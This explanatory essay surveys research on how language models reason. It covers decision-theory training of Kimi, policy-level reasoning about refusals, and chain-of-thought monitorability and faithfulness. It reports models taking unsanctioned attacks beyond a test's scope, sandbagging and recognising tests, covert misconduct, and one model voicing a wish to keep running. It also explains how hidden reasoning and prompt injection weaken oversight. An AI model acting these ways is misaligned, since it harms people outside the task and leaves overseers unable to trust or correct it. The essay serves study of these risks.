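Kimi's training converged on defection after 70 steps and also changed the model's answers about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that, across 1,000 samples, the trained model named causal decision theory as the correct theory 3.4 times as often as before. On a set of 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers changed from matching only evidential decision theory to matching only causal decision theory, while 2 changed in the other direction.

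The experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that training on an average must produce the policy with the best average. It is weaker evidence of how much ordinary training has shaped the models people use. The researchers chose a very simple environment to make the effect easy to produce, and they think developers are very unlikely to train released models on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. Training with many agents could create similar pressure, but it might be weaker and less consistent, and developers might easily override it with other training. One reader who prefers functional decision theory thought that even this theory should probably recommend defecting in the experiment.

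### What models endorse and what they do

The attitude questions come from DTBench, a dataset that Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it now has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of which Oesterheld wrote. The 407 questions with right answers test whether a model understands problems like Newcomb's, and random guessing would get 40 percent of them right. The other 130 are the attitude questions, which ask what the model favours, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

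In the 2024 results, models that understood the problems better were more likely to favour one-boxing, as were models that scored higher on general ability tests. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* found in June 2025 that every model it tested took one box. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* repeated the test with models from early 2026, which still took one box. They also chose to smoke in a puzzle where smoking is harmless but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Evidential decision theory is usually thought to recommend against smoking there, because smoking is a sign of having the gene. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, but also taking two boxes. Functional decision theory fits both answers.

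In the tests that accompanied the Kimi experiment, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also preferred functional decision theory when asked directly, each in 100 out of 100 samples. When Kimi rejected causal decision theory before its extra training, it mostly favoured functional or updateless decision theory.

These answers are weak evidence that the models are committed to policies. Evidential decision theory, which is updateful, also recommends one-boxing when the second box is closed. DTBench scores attitudes by whether they match the evidential or the causal theory, so a high score for either doesn't show that a model would stick to an earlier policy after seeing evidence against it. Testing this would require a problem such as counterfactual mugging, or a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see the million. The models were also trained on many discussions of these puzzles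 and may be repeating a popular answer.

Models' choices vary more than the views they endorse. According to the June 2025 post, a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. In the post's pilot tests, models were less willing to cooperate with a twin than to take one box, although the two problems have much the same structure. The Kimi researchers deliberately picked 32 prompts on which the untrained model cooperated at different rates, so the wording alone could change what it did. In one prompt, two vendors decide whether to hold or slash their prices. In a response from the start of training, the model worked out that slashing is better whatever the other vendor does, then reasoned that an identical model would reach the same conclusion, and chose to hold.

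Small wording changes also affected what the trained model endorsed. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, compared with none before training. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training. In its reasoning, it convinced itself that the forum was right to consider cooperation rational. A model that consistently followed one decision theory would give matching answers to both questions.

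### A thousand people send the same message

Anthropic asks its model Claude to think explicitly about policies. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants, gives the example of 1,000 users asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. Claude should be more hesitant if a user asks for detailed instructions for making such gases.

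The document says that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different intentions send the same message. It suggests that Claude look for the best response to "all the people plausibly sending this message". Some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the harm they could do is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. Anthropic also uses the document in training.

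With a fixed group of senders, this gives the same answer as ordinary updating, for the same reason as with message 17, even though it sounds like updateless choice. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 senders are honest and 10 are malicious, and Claude cannot tell them apart. If answering an honest sender is worth 1 and answering a malicious one does 20 units of harm, the policy of answering is worth $990-200=790$. For a single message, answering is worth 0.79, the same total divided by 1,000. With one malicious sender in a million, refusing is better by both calculations once the harm is more than 999,999 times the benefit to an honest sender.

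A model that imagines who would send a particular message is already updating on its text. The two requests about gases call for different responses because different groups of people would send them. The exercise is still useful because it discourages a model from replying only to the most likely sender. In the example, the most likely sender is honest, and a model that considered only that sender would answer no matter how much harm the other 1 percent could do.

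### When the policy changes who sends the message

The equivalence fails if the response affects who asks. Suppose the 990 honest users always send the message, but the number of malicious senders rises from 10 if the assistant always refuses to 60 if it always answers. If the assistant answers a fraction $p$ of the messages, there are $10+50p$ malicious senders, and the policy is worth

$$p\,[990-20(10+50p)]=p\,(790-1000p).$$

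| Share of messages answered | Malicious senders | Average value of answering a message | Total value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 40% | 30 | 0.38 | 156 |
| 79% | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 60 | −0.20 | −210 |

The best policy answers about 40 percent of the messages. At that rate, answering each message still looks worthwhile to an assistant that treats the mix of senders as fixed, so it will answer more of them until it reaches 79 percent, where malicious senders have cancelled out the whole benefit. That policy is ratifiable but worth no more than refusing everyone. Retraining the assistant on recent messages could gradually lead to the same policy. If developers fully optimised it for each month's senders, it could instead alternate between answering everyone and refusing everyone.

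If people react only to replies the assistant has actually given, a far-sighted updateful agent can avoid this loss by counting later misuse as a consequence of its current answer. A chatbot that judges each conversation separately doesn't count that misuse. Updateless choice makes a difference only when people respond, as Omega does, to what the model would do.

Users can change what they send once they learn what a system does with it. Bell and colleagues give the example of people who avoid watching a cat video because they know cat videos will then fill their recommendations. Someone who learns that a chatbot refuses a question can reword it or give a different reason for asking. Anthropic suggests that thinking about policies can also help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. If there are five pieces and the user needs all of them to cause harm, the harm from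 supplying one depends on how the model treats the other four. Within one conversation the model can see the earlier requests, but across five separate conversations it can account for them only by following a policy.

Attackers go further and search for messages that get the wrong response. Suppose a model wrongly helps with one in 10,000 ways of wording a dangerous request. Someone who tries 10,000 wordings at random has a 63 percent chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time. The model's average error on ordinary messages is a poor measure of this risk, because the attacker chooses messages to exploit the policy's errors. Developers therefore pay people to look for such weaknesses before attackers find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a programme with hundreds of participants, and an automated system the company built to search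 for the same kind of weakness.

Other agents may also predict a model before dealing with it. Anthropic expects Claude to negotiate for one person against an AI agent that represents another, and that agent could itself be a copy of Claude. Such an opponent can predict Claude without reading its weights. As Bell and colleagues point out, it can estimate an agent's probabilities by sampling, and anyone with access to the same model can rehearse the negotiation many times.

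Suppose a model is selling an item worth \$60 to the model's owner, and the buyer would pay up to \$100. If rehearsals show that the model accepts \$65, the buyer will offer \$65. Once that offer is final, the owner gains \$5 if the model accepts and nothing if it refuses, so accepting is best. But if rehearsals had shown that the model refuses anything below \$90, the buyer would have offered \$90, and the owner would have gained \$30.

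## How does in-context reasoning change what deployed models do?

A buyer who rehearses a negotiation with a model learns which offers it accepts, but not why. The weights may favour refusing low offers whatever the model writes first, or the refusal may depend on what it works out in its chain of thought. Researchers can test this by keeping the weights fixed and changing the reasoning. If $z$ is a chain of thought, the probability that the model gives reply $a$ to input $x$ is

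$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_z q(z\mid x)\,r(a\mid x,z),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model writes $z$, and $r$ is the probability that it then gives reply $a$.

Suppose a model recalls a relevant rule in 90 percent of its chains of thought about a dangerous request. It refuses 98 percent of the time when it recalls the rule and 60 percent of the time when it doesn't, or about 94 percent overall. If researchers delete the rule whenever it comes up, the refusal rate drops to 60 percent. The reasoning therefore has a large effect on refusals, but the model learned to recall the rule in training, since $q$ and $r$ both come from the same weights.

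### What models can do without writing anything down

The simplest experiment is to make a model answer immediately. In Yu and colleagues' distillation study, a Llama 2 model that did this got less than 8 percent of school mathematics problems right. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (December 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested newer models on easy competition problems. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could immediately answer half of the problems that take a typical competitor about three and a half minutes, and that this time had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more reliable than the number of minutes.

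Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied where this ability comes from. They work at OpenAI, and found that it improves as a model gets better at the task of pretraining, predicting the next token. The usual measure of that skill is perplexity,

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

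where $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of a text and $T$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

A likely explanation is that writers leave out steps. When a textbook prints only the answer to an exercise, a network can predict that answer well only if it does some of the calculation inside a forward pass. Pretraining would then reward hidden calculation even though nobody intended it.

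*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the pseudonymous draganover (2026), reports further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning. Models with lower perplexity are often larger, so a correlation across finished models doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better prediction and how much from having more room to compute.

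Wang, Low and colleagues found that some architectural changes also improve direct answers. A looped language model does more computation in each forward pass by reusing the same layers, as does the repeating network that Ghugare and colleagues tested on control tasks.

In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra model seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes two proposed explanations. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes and so need fewer tokens to recover from them, or Astra may be a looped network, as some people have speculated. Either way, a reader could follow less of the model's behaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*) tested new models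 before release and found that many of the properties that help overseers catch undesirable behaviour are getting weaker.

### Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

A model that can answer directly may still write a chain of thought, and that text may have little effect on the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning off at different points and asking for an answer. They also inserted a mistake, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed.

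Having the complete reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of mostly factual science questions. On the science questions, then, the model's answer was usually determined before it wrote anything.

A model may have used its reasoning even if its answer stays the same when the reasoning is removed. A student who knows that $12\times12=144$ and also works it out on paper will give the same answer if someone takes the paper away. Inserting a mistake into the reasoning is a better test, because a model that relies on the text should be misled.

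Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length. This gave the model extra forward passes but no intermediate results, and it didn't help. Later models can benefit somewhat from such padding. In a second study, Greenblatt found that repeating a problem several times in the prompt raised Opus 4.5's direct score from about 45 to 51 percent.

Another test changes the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions the change. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right option was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions and justified it with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern. Reasoning models do this too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints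 to questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) concludes from findings like these that a better reader of the reasoning isn't enough, because the relevant information has to be in the text.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and finds that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. The paper distinguishes several levels of this need and finds failures at three of them. Some researchers had hoped that the problem would disappear on hard questions. They reasoned that if a model can't reach the answer without writing out its working, it can't have made up the working afterwards.

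Suppose a model decides on a loan by writing out the applicant's income and debts and dividing one by the other. It couldn't do the division without writing it out, so the text is necessary. But if the applicant's name affects how much debt the model accepts, the text may show every step of the arithmetic and nothing about the name.

Training also affects how informative the reasoning is. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) finds that after developers train a model to reason more briefly, its reasoning is usually a worse guide to how it will answer related questions. The models' outputs still acknowledged the influence of biasing material about as often as before. Where they did so less often, the size of the drop depended on how much training had shortened the reasoning, not on its final length.

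*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats a chain of thought as another internal representation that the network learned because it helped produce good outputs. On this view, we shouldn't expect it to be a complete account, but developers can train it to be more complete. The paper's training method made the reasoning a better predictor of behaviour on three safety benchmarks, including in models whose reasoning had not been degraded beforehand.

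### Teaching a model to reason about rules

Reasoning can affect a model's safety as well as its accuracy. Developers used to teach models to refuse dangerous requests mainly by example. People or other models judged replies against a written policy, and the model being trained had to infer the rules from those judgments, without access to the policy. A model trained on many refusals of requests for bomb-making instructions might learn to refuse anything that mentions explosives, including a question from a quarry's safety officer.

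OpenAI published an alternative in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, December 2024). The method starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training, teaches it the text of the rules, and trains it to apply them in its chain of thought.

1. The researchers put the safety rules relevant to a prompt $x$ into the model's input, and the model reasons about them before it replies.
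2. A second model, which can also see the rules, scores the results, and the researchers keep the good ones.
3. They delete the rules from the input and train the model to produce both the reasoning $z$ and the reply $y$ without them, by maximising

$$\sum_{(x,z,y)}\log p_\theta(z,y\mid x).$$

4. Reinforcement learning then rewards replies that follow the rules. The judge sees the rules and the reply but not the reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that merely looks good.

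This is a form of distillation, but Guan and colleagues deleted the rules and kept the reasoning, whereas Yu and colleagues deleted the reasoning. The finished model has the rules in its weights and uses inference compute to work out how they apply. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, a user disguises a request with a simple code and adds instructions meant to override the model's training. The model decodes the message, identifies the request, recalls the relevant rule, and refuses.

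OpenAI used the method on its o-series reasoning models. When it released the first of these, o1-preview, it published the following comparison in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model without such reasoning.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to ordinary harmful prompts | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Safe replies to difficult harmful prompts | 71.4% | 93.4% |
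| StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to adversarial prompts (0 to 1) | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Helpful replies to harmless prompts that look harmful | 92.4% | 97.6% |

The StrongREJECT score counts only the most effective tenth of the adversarial techniques for each prompt. The last row matters because a model could do well on all the others by refusing everything. Refusals of dangerous requests became more reliable and unnecessary refusals became rarer, as one would expect from a model that had learned a rule instead of a list of alarming words.

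But o1-preview differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning. Guan and colleagues better isolated the effect of reasoning by varying how long the same model reasoned. More reasoning improved its score on StrongREJECT but made little difference on easier tests. Recognising a disguised dangerous request apparently takes more computation at run time than recognising an open one, which takes hardly any.

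### When longer reasoning helps and when it hurts

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, attacked o1-preview and o1-mini in several ways while varying how long the models reasoned. In one test, the model had to answer a question using a web page in which an attacker had hidden instructions. In many of the tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer, although nobody had trained the models against those attacks.

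Longer reasoning worked well when the task had a clear right answer, such as a sum, or a clear instruction to follow. It worked less well when the model had to decide whether a request was acceptable under an ambiguous policy. An attacker could then look for wording that the policy seemed to allow, and longer reasoning doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The researchers also found that an attacker can sometimes get a model to reason too little or unproductively.

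Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made answers worse on some of the tasks they designed for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one question, someone had an apple and an orange, and the model had to say how many pieces of fruit there were. The question also included an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit. The answer is two, but Claude models got such questions wrong more often when they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant number. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions better, but tended to apply a familiar solution to questions that only resembled a well-known puzzle.

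In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With little reasoning, they relied on hours spent studying, the most useful fact. With more reasoning, they gave more weight to plausible but less useful facts, such as sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues also asked models about their own future. Claude Sonnet 4 more often wrote that it wished to keep running when it reasoned for longer. These answers may not predict what it would do.

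One reason long reasoning can go wrong is that each step may introduce a bad premise. If each paragraph has a 1 percent chance of introducing one that the model then keeps, the chance of at least one is about 10 percent after 10 paragraphs and 63 percent after 100. Models can also catch their own mistakes, so reasoning helps when they correct errors faster than they introduce them. A mathematics problem offers many more chances to check a step than a question about one's own preferences does.

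### From detailed rules to judgment

Ambiguous policies like those in Zaremba and colleagues' tests are a problem for anyone who writes rules for a model. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier version was very detailed. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it was meant to cover every reason OpenAI wants its models to refuse a request, and it also gave default guidance on tone and formatting.

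In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the five. A model should normally treat instructions as the clearest evidence of what people want, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. OpenAI also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgment for situations that no instruction covers.

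A detailed rule is a part of the policy that people have worked out in advance. Replacing it with a value leaves more for the model to work out when the request arrives, which avoids the problem Ginsberg saw in universal plans for robots. But it is easier to check whether a model followed a detailed rule than whether it exercised good judgment, and a model reasoning from a value may reach different conclusions in two conversations about the same problem.

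In-context reasoning still requires work in advance. The firm limits remain, and training still has to give the model its values and teach it how to weigh them. OpenAI says it is exploring ways to train models to understand the reasons behind its principles. Anthropic similarly advises Claude to imagine everyone who might send a message, which gives the model a way to reason about a request but leaves the conclusion open.

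### An attack that the model judged harmful

Relying on judgment assumes that a model will act on the judgments it makes. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, let researchers check this. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In one run, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that these actions caused no real-world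 harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated characters. If that belief caused the attack, evidence that the people were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

When a model's work on a long task no longer fits in its context, the system commonly replaces the earlier text with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions. Separately, starting from the same summary, they asked the model directly about the maintainer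 and the scope of the test.

Mythos 5's answers changed as expected. After about four edits on average, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent, but it was clearly much lower than before. The direct prohibition therefore had a large effect, although the researchers had detected no effect from facts that would have let the model infer the same prohibition.

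Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 did not. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

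### Is the attack a stored tendency?

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that the model's statements about the target kept the attack going, since correcting them didn't change what the model did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model used "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task.

The researchers support this with a list of 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid arguments they found pointed towards a simulated maintainer, whereas ordinary carelessness should produce mistakes in both directions. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so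 a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the transcripts that contained an attack also contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A direct question forces a model to reason about harm, which may explain much of the gap between its answers and its actions.

It is harder to conclude that the weights contain a general tendency to attack. Training had stored both the answers and the attacks in the same weights, and the input determined which appeared. Every edited summary still described a long effort leading up to an attack, so a model that continued the plan may have been following its context more than any preference of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues think alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm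 this.

Comparing models gives better evidence of a difference in training. The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and gave them to eight models. The table shows how often each model tried to attack someone outside the test, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
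|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

All eight models could reason at length about the same kinds of situation, so the differences between them must come largely from what training put into their weights. Why a model behaved as it did matters as much as how often it did so. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mostly because something prevented it, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might well have done so.

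The newer Anthropic models' rates may also be low because the models recognized the tests. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2 percent of Mythos 5's transcripts, but much more often in those of the newer models. Astra's results are similarly hard to interpret because it stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

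### Reasoning about being tested

A model that recognises tests can pass them and still behave differently elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 80 percent of evaluations but only 1 percent of real conversations, evaluators will see it misbehave 2 percent of the time and users 9.9 percent. The model follows the same policy in both settings, but the evaluators' inputs don't represent real conversations.

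OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model, when the scenario it was given doesn't include this. The paper examines how such reasoning arises in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning on practical skills, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model recognised the test's purpose rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, though nobody had trained it on such tests. The model never mistook capability tests for alignment tests, but it did reason more about grading when taking them.

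In a scenario where the model could falsify a log, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase was not simply due to the model writing more. The model also responded to incentives. In one scenario, the researchers told it that a score above a certain threshold would prevent its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in this version, not when a score below the threshold would prevent release.

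OpenAI's safety and alignment training came later, and its effects varied widely between scenarios. The table compares the model late in its skills training with the released version.

| Scenario | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
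| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |

The apparent success in the first row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about being graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. This becomes harder to settle as models get better at reasoning without writing.

An earlier study by many of the same researchers shows that this reasoning can affect what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used deliberative alignment to teach o3 and o4-mini rules against covert misconduct. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the trained models also reasoned more often about being tested, and when the researchers reduced such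 thoughts in the reasoning, covert actions became more common. The measured improvement therefore overstates what the rules achieved on their own.

Reasoning about oversight does not always make a model's actions more aligned. In several of the 2026 scenarios, o3 reasoned a great deal about oversight and took misaligned actions at a high rate. A model can recognise a test of alignment but guess wrongly what the test rewards, for example by concluding that it should follow a dangerous instruction.

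This reasoning is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI found and confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal conversations with its coding system, Codex, and in about 0.03 percent of a sample of ChatGPT replies. The two figures aren't comparable, because they come from different models and count different things. Both include only reasoning that the models wrote down.
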